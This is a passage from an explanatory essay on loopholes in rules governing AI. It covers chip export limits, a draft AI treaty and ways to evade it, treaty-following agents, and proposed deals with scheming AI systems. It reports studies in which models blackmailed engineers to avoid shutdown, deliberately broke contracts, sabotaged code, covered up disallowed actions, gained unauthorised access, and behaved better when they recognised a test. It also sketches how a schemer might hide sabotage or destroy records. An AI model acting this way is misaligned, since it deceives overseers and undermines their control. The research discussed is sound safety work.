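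Detailed rules are easier to verify, because inspectors can count launchers or measure a silo. But such rules also encourage effort on whatever they leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that if an agent has two tasks and only one is measurable, a strong reward for the measurable task can draw effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching.

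SALT I's limits on launchers had a similar effect. But treaty drafters cannot simply drop the measurable limits, because those are the ones inspectors can check.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with detailed lists. This takes more work to negotiate and administer, and someone still has to decide disputed cases under the general ban. Kolt warns that the AI systems that draft laws and the ones that decide cases could be built on the same underlying model, in which case a judge relying on AI might miss the same gaps as the drafters.

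## What would agreements between states about AI have to close?

Any agreement about AI needs something that other governments can count. Most proposals use computation, because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train the largest models. These proposals set a compute threshold, a legal limit stated as an amount of computation or as the performance of a chip. The American rules on exporting chips to China have used such a limit since 2022. Within about a month, the chip designer Nvidia was selling a product that fell just below it.

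### Chips built to fit American export limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

1. It had a performance score of 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824.
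2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The second condition was probably meant to exempt gaming chips, which compute quickly but have slow links to other chips. It also created the gap that Nvidia used. The company cut the link speed of its two best chips to 400 gigabytes a second without changing their performance scores, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

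| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell until the 2023 revision |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Free to sell until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free to sell until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Licences granted from December 2025 |

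In October 2023 the department dropped the test of link speed. It kept the limit of 4,800 and added lower limits that began at 2,400 for most chips. It also counted performance per square millimetre of silicon, so that sellers could not get round the rule with many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was much worse than the H100 at training models, but it could read its own memory faster. Neither version of the rule limited memory speed, which often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model.

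Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, she would control the new chip the next day. But the H20, one such chip, stayed on sale until April 2025. The Trump administration then halted exports and reversed itself three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

By 2026 Nvidia no longer needed a gap in the rules, because the government has been licensing sales of the H200, which scores more than three times the 2023 limit. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) summarises records released by a House committee, which show that the government approved about 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler,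 the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". China was also restricting imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Companies can still use chips abroad over the internet, so a rule about where chips go doesn't reliably control who uses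 them.

The A800 resembles the 10,000-ton cruiser because the rule measured two properties and the designer gave up the one its customers needed less. The American government could revise its rule after a year without anyone's consent, which the parties to a treaty cannot do. But it could abandon the limit just as easily, and the licences of 2026 allowed far more powerful chips than the A800 or H20.

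### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed public draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building such AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a revised text.

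The draft counts the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs advance approval, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3. The thresholds in existing laws are 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California, and crossing them mostly triggers safety and reporting duties.

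Counting operations requires knowing where the chips are. The draft therefore requires each country to register any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small group of unregistered chips could not easily break the main limit by itself.

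Several of the draft's provisions are aimed at loopholes. Chips can save resources by doing less precise arithmetic, so the draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Separate machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links join them or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Governments may not split up or reassign chips to stay below the registration size. If anyone exceeds the training limits without permission, the parties will assume that the aim was superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

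### Testing the draft against four ways round it

**More efficient algorithms** keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²², few enough to need no report, after about four years at the slowest rate and just over a year at the fastest.

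The draft addresses this by restricting research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models, so interviewing them and following their careers seems feasible. This is still probably the weakest part of the draft, because a new training method needs no factory and may need only a few people. Barnett also points out that tracking researchers would achieve much less if AI could do the research, and AI already does a growing share of it at the leading companies.

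The draft also lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days. A council must approve the change for it to last longer. In the website version, approval requires a majority of the council's 15 members, which would be faster than the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

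**Training split across sites.** A developer could divide a large run across many clusters that are each too small to register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up cash payments to avoid the reports that banks must file on large ones. The draft's limit applies to the whole run wherever the chips are, so this would be a violation rather than a loophole, but it would be hard to detect. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled this and found that a well-funded developer could exceed the draft's main limit this way, although much larger runs became very inefficient.

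Rahman's finding is more convincing because he works at MIRI, which had little reason to want it. He recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their computing speed, which he expects to make evasion much harder and easier to detect, but not impossible. The website version measures only speed, but the text in Scher and colleagues' paper now has a memory limit too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes more broadly that if small clusters can be pooled, inspectors have to monitor them too.

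A developer can train a small model to imitate the answers of a bigger one, a technique called distillation. The computation that went into the bigger model does not count towards the small model's total. The draft's definitions and training limits do not name this technique. For runs above 10²², inspectors can examine the training data and refuse any method that is not on the approved list, but they do not check smaller runs.

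The ban on large runs does limit the damage, because it stops developers from training better models to imitate. But Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models already above the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. The draft leaves these models in use and only limits how much further they may be trained.

The training limits do not count inference, the computation used to run a finished model, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. Scher and colleagues allowed inference with existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much, but that judgement is now out of date.

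The draft is also unclear about whether it restricts research into inference. Its text restricts research that improves "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", but the drafters' notes on the same article include algorithms used in inference. A government that wanted to continue inference research could rely on the narrower text, and its rivals could cite the notes or the article's general aim of stopping progress towards superintelligence. The parties could settle this with a few words before signing.

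Limiting use directly would be much harder than limiting training. According to Barnett, developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

### Exemptions and vetoes in the draft

The draft also allows exemptions by purpose, letting officials approve larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing. The whaling convention let each government issue its own permits, but under the draft an international body would have to agree. A general-purpose model can also help with medicine, though, so the body would need something like the ICJ's test of whether the size of a programme fits its stated aim.

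A bigger problem is who may order an inspection. In the website version, a majority of the 15-member council could send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice. The later version requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues give both countries this power because no agreement would work without the two of them. Each would still have its satellites and spies, and inspectors would be permanently present at registered sites. But the veto removes much of the value of surprise inspections, which are meant for unregistered sites.

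Leaving the treaty would be difficult. The website version has the usual clause on "extraordinary events", but a departing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Other states could still sabotage or bomb its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. In Fred Iklé's terms, such attacks would be punitive rather than restorative. The threat of attack might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine it working against a nuclear power.

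### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A different proposal would build the restraint into the AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, builds on an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for "law-following AI". Under that earlier proposal, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would be loyal to whoever they work for but refuse to break the law. A treaty-following agent would likewise obey its government unless an order, or a step towards carrying it out, would breach a named treaty.

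The worry in the paper is that obedient agents without such limits would make cheating easier, because they are less likely than human officials to refuse an illegal order or leak it. It cites experiments in which people found it easier to get machines to cheat for them than to get other people to do so. Other governments would also struggle to tell whether an agent had broken a treaty on orders or on its own initiative.

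One way to build a treaty-following agent would be to have it reason in writing before it acts:

1. The agent looks for possible treaty problems in its goal and its planned steps.
2. It finds the relevant clauses and works through the plausible readings of them.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body named in the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates whether the risk of a breach is within a level that the treaty accepts.
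5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another course. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Language models can already do some of this. In 2025, AI-written legal arguments were entered anonymously in the Jessup moot court, a leading international law competition for students. The judges gave them average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weak.

The procedure would help more against violations than against loopholes. An agent that checks only whether an action is lawful will use a true loophole, since the chance of a breach is close to zero. Its skill in reading treaties might also make it good at finding loopholes. The paper suggests that treaty-following agents would let states show each other that they respect a treaty's intent as well as its letter, but that depends on how the treaty requires agents to interpret it. Agents that simply apply Article 31 of the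 Vienna Convention will still be free to use most true loopholes.

The parties could also write longer treaties, because agents can read them quickly. The paper suggests including rules for individual military bases, rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears, and responses to loopholes that testers find in advance. This could close many gaps, but the paper acknowledges that longer texts can also bring more ambiguities and contradictions.

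### How could other states check a treaty-following agent?

Governments could publish the instructions they give their agents and jointly test one another's agents until they agreed that the agents interpreted the treaty acceptably. Each government would still have to confirm that the agents its rivals actually used were the ones it had tested. Many of those agents would run on military or intelligence computers, so transparency would again conflict with secrecy. The proposal may reduce the need for human inspectors but would not remove it.

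Test results are also imperfect evidence. Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, and their written reasoning may not show how they reached a decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law. The models could describe the correct method, but further questioning showed that they had not used it and had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. Models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, so each government's agents might drift towards readings that favour it.

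The easiest way round the scheme is to use an agent it does not cover. The paper concentrates on agents that states deploy and mostly leaves aside those of private companies. If the treaty covered only the defence ministry's agents, a government could give the forbidden task to another department, much as the Soviet Union reassigned army divisions to the navy. It could also hire a contractor or use human staff. The paper considers covering more agents, up to every one operating from a country's territory, but that would require checking far more systems.

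Under current international law, a state might not be responsible for what a highly autonomous agent does, so a breach by the agent might not count as a breach by the state. The paper recommends treating such an agent's actions as those of the state that deploys it. The parties could write this rule into the treaty, and leaving it out would be a serious mistake.

### Would rivals cheat?

Supporters of an agreement rely mainly on large-scale computing being hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. New chips are easier to track, because TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones and ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*,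 agree that splitting training across sites makes it harder to detect, but argue that export controls remain useful.

Some critics doubt that such agreements would last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Mueller's view that AI computation is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all such infrastructure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that an international treaty was unrealistic because each side would gain too much by racing ahead. He wanted the United States to keep its lead instead.

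The secret Soviet biological weapons programme somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's argument, since a lead in AI could be worth more than those weapons were. Scher and colleagues accept part of his argument. Their draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that decided to break out of the agreement might do so quickly, leaving other governments little time to respond.

The argument against signing because a rival will cheat is stronger for some promises than for others. A ban on secret research would be very hard to verify, but a limit on giant data centres would be fairly easy to verify for as long as training needs them. Refusing to sign anything would also give up the information that inspections provide. A government that expects its rival to cheat may therefore do best to sign only limits it can check, and to keep the means to respond if the rival breaks them.

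Delay would make even those limits harder to agree on. Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips, much as the Soviet army moved its tanks beyond the Urals before the CFE treaty. Chips are also much easier to hide than tanks.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No government has proposed anything close to the MIRI draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist. But after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

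In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's report on the talks (November 2026) notes that no written statement included this agreement.

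The Leap Day understanding with North Korea also began with separate accounts and no common text. Neither government has published a definition of a guardrail. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that someone switched the system on that morning. These differences don't matter much while the two countries are only talking, but either could later claim that its own version was the agreement.

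In the text of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company decide that testing is inappropriate, so the promise to test would be hard to break.

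The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest to producing a treaty. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

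The experts will have to decide what counts as an autonomous weapon. Many warships already carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human deciding on each shot, and their navies will want to keep them. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would cover those guns, so negotiators will probably look for a narrower definition, as the delegates did with gas shells in 1899.

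## Could people make a binding bargain with a more capable AI system?

A treaty about AI binds governments, and even a treaty-following agent works only if its developers train it as intended. If they fail, they may produce a misaligned AI that hides its goals and behaves well only while misbehaving would not benefit it. AI safety researchers call such a system a schemer, and some of them think people should offer it a deal.

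### What would the AI sell?

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris made the case in June 2025 in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. Redwood is a Californian group that studies how to use AI safely when nobody can be sure of its goals. Under their proposal, the AI would sell things like these:

- evidence that it is misaligned, such as a demonstration that it can reason covertly
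- honest effort on safety research instead of quiet sabotage
- information about security holes, or about signals that copies of the AI use to collude
- restraint, such as not trying to take over the company that runs it

An AI is not a legal person and cannot enforce a contract, so the company would donate money to a foundation and earmark it for that AI. The foundation's trustees would have to serve the AI's interests without breaking the law or endangering humanity. They might buy computing time for it to work out what it wants, give to a cause it favours, or invest the money. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society was stable and investigators could judge whether the AI had cooperated. The AI would then mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company.

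The deal also has to reach every copy of the AI. A model normally retains nothing from a conversation once it ends, so only the copy that negotiated would have the terms. The company could add a summary of the deal to later prompts or train the model on documents about it, which Redwood Research considers probably the best option.

The proposal applies to "early" schemers, AIs with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable successor to replace it. It could help the successor seize power, but the successor might have quite different goals and would have made no promise to share what it gained. People, unlike the successor, already exist and can make an offer, so even a modest payment might be the AI's best option. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking control would have much less reason to accept.

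Deals could make sense for only a short period. Redwood guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can do AI research without human help. If capabilities jump suddenly, a company might go straight from a system it can control without a deal to one that would demand more than the company can offer.

### Is there a price both sides would accept?

Suppose the AI would accept a payment of at least a, and people would pay up to b for what it offers. If the two sides trusted each other completely, they could agree on any price between a and b. But suppose the AI thinks people will really pay with probability p, and people think the AI will really deliver with probability q. If each side must commit before seeing what the other does, the AI needs a promise of at least a/p, while people can offer at most qb. A deal is then possible only if:

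pq ≥ a/b

With invented values of $30 million for a and $100 million for b, the results look like this:

| AI's trust that people will pay (p) | People's trust that the AI will deliver (q) | Least the AI would accept | Most people would offer | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $30m | $100m | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $60m | $50m | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | $60m | $100m | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | $30m | $50m | Yes |

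Mistrust on both sides can prevent a deal that would benefit both, but removing it on one side may be enough to make the deal possible. People can have more reason to trust the AI if they buy only what they can check before they pay. They can give the AI more reason to trust them by paying in a form they cannot take back.

Even with perfect trust, there is sometimes nothing to trade. If the company's monitoring already gets good work out of the AI, the company gains little from a deal. If the AI wants something people find abhorrent, they should refuse whatever it offers in return. And if it wants something very easy to provide, such as more of the tasks it prefers, developers arguably ought to provide that without asking for anything in exchange.

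### Loopholes on both sides

An AI that promised to report security holes could report the minor ones and keep the most serious ones to itself. It could also stop looking for new ones, so it had nothing to report. Paying for evidence of past scheming might even cause more scheming. As Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out, a price of $5,000 for each piece of evidence would reward an AI that schemed and saved the evidence. The factories that apparently made extra HFC-23 to earn credits for burning it had the same incentive. Buyers could pay only for conduct that predates the offer, but models learn from the internet, where people already discuss such deals, so an AI might start preparing before any company made an offer.

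It may also be unclear who made the promise. A deal made in one chat might not bind the model's other copies or personas. A copy that had never seen the deal would have a better excuse for ignoring it than the Soviet Union, which signed the CFE treaty and then claimed that its naval tanks were exempt.

People would have even more room to cheat, because they write the AI's prompts, choose its training data and can read its replies before deciding what to do. They could make a fake offer to trick the AI into confessing, then retrain it and pay nothing. They could also keep to the terms of a deal while defeating its purpose. Under Redwood's proposal, the AI may spend its money on anything that isn't harmful, but would receive most of it only once society is stable. Somebody has to decide what counts as "harmful" and "stable", and timid trustees could refuse every request. The AI could not take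 them to court by itself.

### Quick checks, delayed judgment and honesty

The simplest remedy is to buy only what people can check at once. If an AI that has always done badly on a test of dangerous skills does far better when offered payment, it has shown that it was holding back. If it points to a flaw it planted in some code, engineers can check the code. The company can then pay immediately without predicting the AI's future conduct. But as with counting silos under SALT I, people can't always check what they care about. They can confirm that a reported flaw exists, but not that the AI reported every flaw it planted.

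Redwood Research proposes waiting to check promises that nobody can verify yet. Future investigators should have trustworthy AI and better tools for examining a model's internals. If the company has kept the right records, these investigators could find out whether the AI sabotaged its work or withheld useful ideas. In the meantime, the AI has a stake in people remaining in control, since otherwise it may never be paid. The prospect of later payment would not influence an AI that cared only about the next year.

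Most of the payment must stay in escrow until then. Canada had nothing left to withhold by the time one of India's scientists called the 1974 device a bomb.

Delayed judgment also needs complete records that investigators can search reliably. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and it reported three in July. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January, in those transcripts. The omission was accidental, but a scheming AI with access to the records might delete them.

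Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* deals with the human side of the bargain. An AI has good reason to doubt any offer, because researchers routinely test models with invented situations. The essay proposes three policies:

1. **No deception about deals.** Staff would not lie to an AI when offering it a deal, and would not run experiments with fake offers.
2. **An honesty string.** The company would choose a sequence of characters and never lie to the AI in a prompt that contained it. It would filter the string out of ordinary users' messages so that they could not exploit it.
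3. **Compensation.** If an AI helped people at its own expense, especially after they had misled it, the company would later try to make up the loss. It would save the model so that investigators could work out what it was owed.

These policies would still allow most safety tests, including fake opportunities to seize power, but they leave gaps. The essay concedes that it is vague which experiments are too similar to a real deal. A company could still lie wherever the honesty string is absent, and the compensation policy only commits it to try to compensate, up to some maximum. A company that wants to test a model on every plausible input would also have to warn the model that some offers may be false, which would make real offers to it less credible.

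Researchers have a mixed record so far of keeping deals with AI models. An earlier study of "sleeper agents", models trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears, put a model in a situation much like a deal. The model confessed, but the researchers did not follow through, and Redwood Research's honesty essay recommends against repeating this. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to unwanted tasks instead of misleading the researchers. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money made no more difference than letting Claude take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

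### How do AI agents behave under contracts?

In many of these deals, the AI would have to do its part first. It cannot take back a confession, for example, and people could then give it as little as they liked in return. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*.

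In their game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants it. Without a contract, the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the money and then offer almost nothing. An option to buy at $15,000 protects the seller if the buyer has no other way to get the product, because the buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product. The option doesn't protect the seller if the buyer can drop it and name a lower price.

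An earlier laboratory experiment had put people in the same position:

| Terms | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

People may have treated the option price as a fair benchmark even when the buyer could ignore it, but the agents did not. Removing the instruction to maximise profit made no difference in a follow-up that tested three of these contracts. An AI like these may see no value in a promise that people can revise after it confesses, which is another argument for escrow. But the agents played each game only once, so the results don't show how they would treat a partner they expected to meet again.

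AI agents also break contracts themselves. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tested three leading models on supplier contracts, and they broke the terms in 16 to 90 per cent of games against a partner that was keeping to them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, usually because, as the customer, it withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived. Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate. Telling the agents not to break the contract first, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 3 and 13 per cent.

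These were plain violations, so automatic enforcement might have prevented many of them. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested such enforcement in a board game in which two agents wrote their own contracts. Each needed coloured chips that the other held. On boards where neither could finish alone, the results were:

| Contract | Games in which both agents finished |
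|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Carried out by a computer program | 79% |
| In ordinary language, interpreted by another model | 46% |

Without a contract, the agents broke an average of 32 per cent of their informal promises across all boards, ranging from 1 to 94 per cent depending on the model. Loopholes do not seem to explain why contracts in ordinary language did poorly, since both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. Agents with a contract in ordinary language made fewer additional trades, apparently because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed.

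A program can transfer chips automatically, but it cannot easily decide whether an AI has sabotaged a research project.

### One promise written three ways

Suppose an AI promises not to sabotage safety research. The parties could write the promise in several ways:

| Form | Possible wording | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| List of acts | The AI will not insert faults in safety code, alter test results or delete data. | Steer researchers towards ideas it expects to fail |
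| Purpose clause | The AI will not act, or hold back, in order to make safety research less effective. | Claim an honest disagreement about which research matters |
| Delayed judgment | The trustees will pay once a panel with better tools finds that the AI did not sabotage safety research. | Destroy the records, or seize control before the panel meets |

Engineers can enforce much of the list by inspecting code and repeating experiments. But the list has the same weakness as the gas declaration of 1899, which banned projectiles that spread gas but not the release of gas from cylinders. The parties could add bad advice, slow work and unreadable code to the list one at a time, but the model in SocioHack often got around similar patches by describing the same scheme differently.

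The purpose clause covers all of this, but someone has to judge intent. SALT II's non-circumvention clause had no such judge, and each government kept its own interpretation. If the company judged, it would be deciding what it owed, so an independent panel would have to do it. The panel could use the International Court of Justice's method from the whaling case, comparing what the AI did with what it claimed to be doing. For example, the panel could compare the AI's safety work with its work on equally hard tasks that it had no motive to sabotage. A careful AI could try to hide sabotage by doing slightly worse on both.

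Delayed judgment gives the panel better evidence and gives the AI a reason to behave before the panel meets. Suppose sabotage is worth g to the AI, the escrow holds E, and the panel would detect sabotage with probability c. As before, p is the AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay. By sabotaging, the AI would lose pcE on average, so it does better to keep its promise if pcE is greater than g. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the escrow must be worth more than 2.5 times what the AI would gain from sabotage. If the panel would also convict an innocent AI 30 per cent of the time, the escrow must be worth more than four times the gain, because the AI could lose it even after keeping its promise.

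But withholding the money would not repair the damage. By the time the panel met, people might already have relied on the sabotaged research to build a stronger system. A better contract would probably combine all three forms. The company could pay part early for acts it can check, and hold the rest until a panel has applied the purpose clause.

### Can developers train an AI to honour intent?

A purpose clause would need much less enforcement if the AI cared about the purpose. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, offer some evidence that training can move a model toward caring in this way. They studied a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

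Training Claude on examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced its misconduct on that test only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma cut it to about 1 per cent with far less data, although Claude was never in the dilemma. Training on scenarios close to the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate audits. A list of forbidden acts has much the same weakness, because it covers only the cases its drafters thought of.

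Training documents can also shape a model's values. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could adopt different values after identical later training if they had first learned from different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

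Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that in one model, the effects of similar documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that leading models still sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experimental scenarios.

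In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers may therefore find it harder to tell whether a model is keeping a promise or behaves well only when people are watching.

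These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues studied older models and mostly measured a few kinds of misconduct. But avoiding blackmail doesn't show that a model can keep an agreement in a case its terms left out, and that ability remains largely untested.

An AI would also need a way to work out what the parties meant. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that it imagine what those affected would have agreed to, and rely on ready-made rules when the stakes don't justify the effort. In one version, the best agreement maximises the product of everyone's gains, so an agreement that leaves one party with no gain scores zero. An AI might recognise this way that steering researchers towards dead ends breaks the deal. But, as with the gold rings, knowing what people want would not make it care.

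People would mainly want a bargain with an AI if they suspected that its training had failed, so they could hardly rely on that training to make it keep its word. A bargain might still hold if the training had failed only in part. Redwood Research suggests that some misaligned systems might be "somewhat nice" and prefer deals to aggression partly on principle.

### Authority, power and wants

A company can spend its own money, but it has no authority to promise an AI legal rights or a share of humanity's future resources. Governments might also object to a company negotiating privately with a system it knew to be dangerous. An AI would therefore have reason to doubt a company's promises. A company can avoid most of this problem by offering only what it can pay immediately, but such payments may be too small to persuade an ambitious AI to accept much restraint.

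A sufficiently powerful AI would not need to keep its promises. Redwood Research's honesty essay is not optimistic that any deal would help much against an AI whose takeover was likely to succeed. If an AI gave up an 80 per cent chance of controlling the world, no company could compensate it with anything close to 80 per cent of future resources. This is less damaging to deals with early schemers, which only have to help people discover the danger before they build or deploy the stronger system, not restrain it.

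Proposals for deals may also assume wants that an AI doesn't have. When Transformer's reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it might want from a deal, it replied that "even the AI you asked can't certify its own wants". Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood, told Transformer that an AI does not need inner experiences to make a deal, as long as it acts as if it can make one. Researchers can test whether it acts this way in a single exchange by making an offer to some copies and not to others. Pan's argument is less convincing for promises that must last for years, because a model whose apparent goals change from one prompt to the next has no stable interest for the trustees to serve.

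A model might also claim to be a schemer just because it has read about such deals. Redwood Research would therefore probably pay only if the AI had really been scheming and could help.
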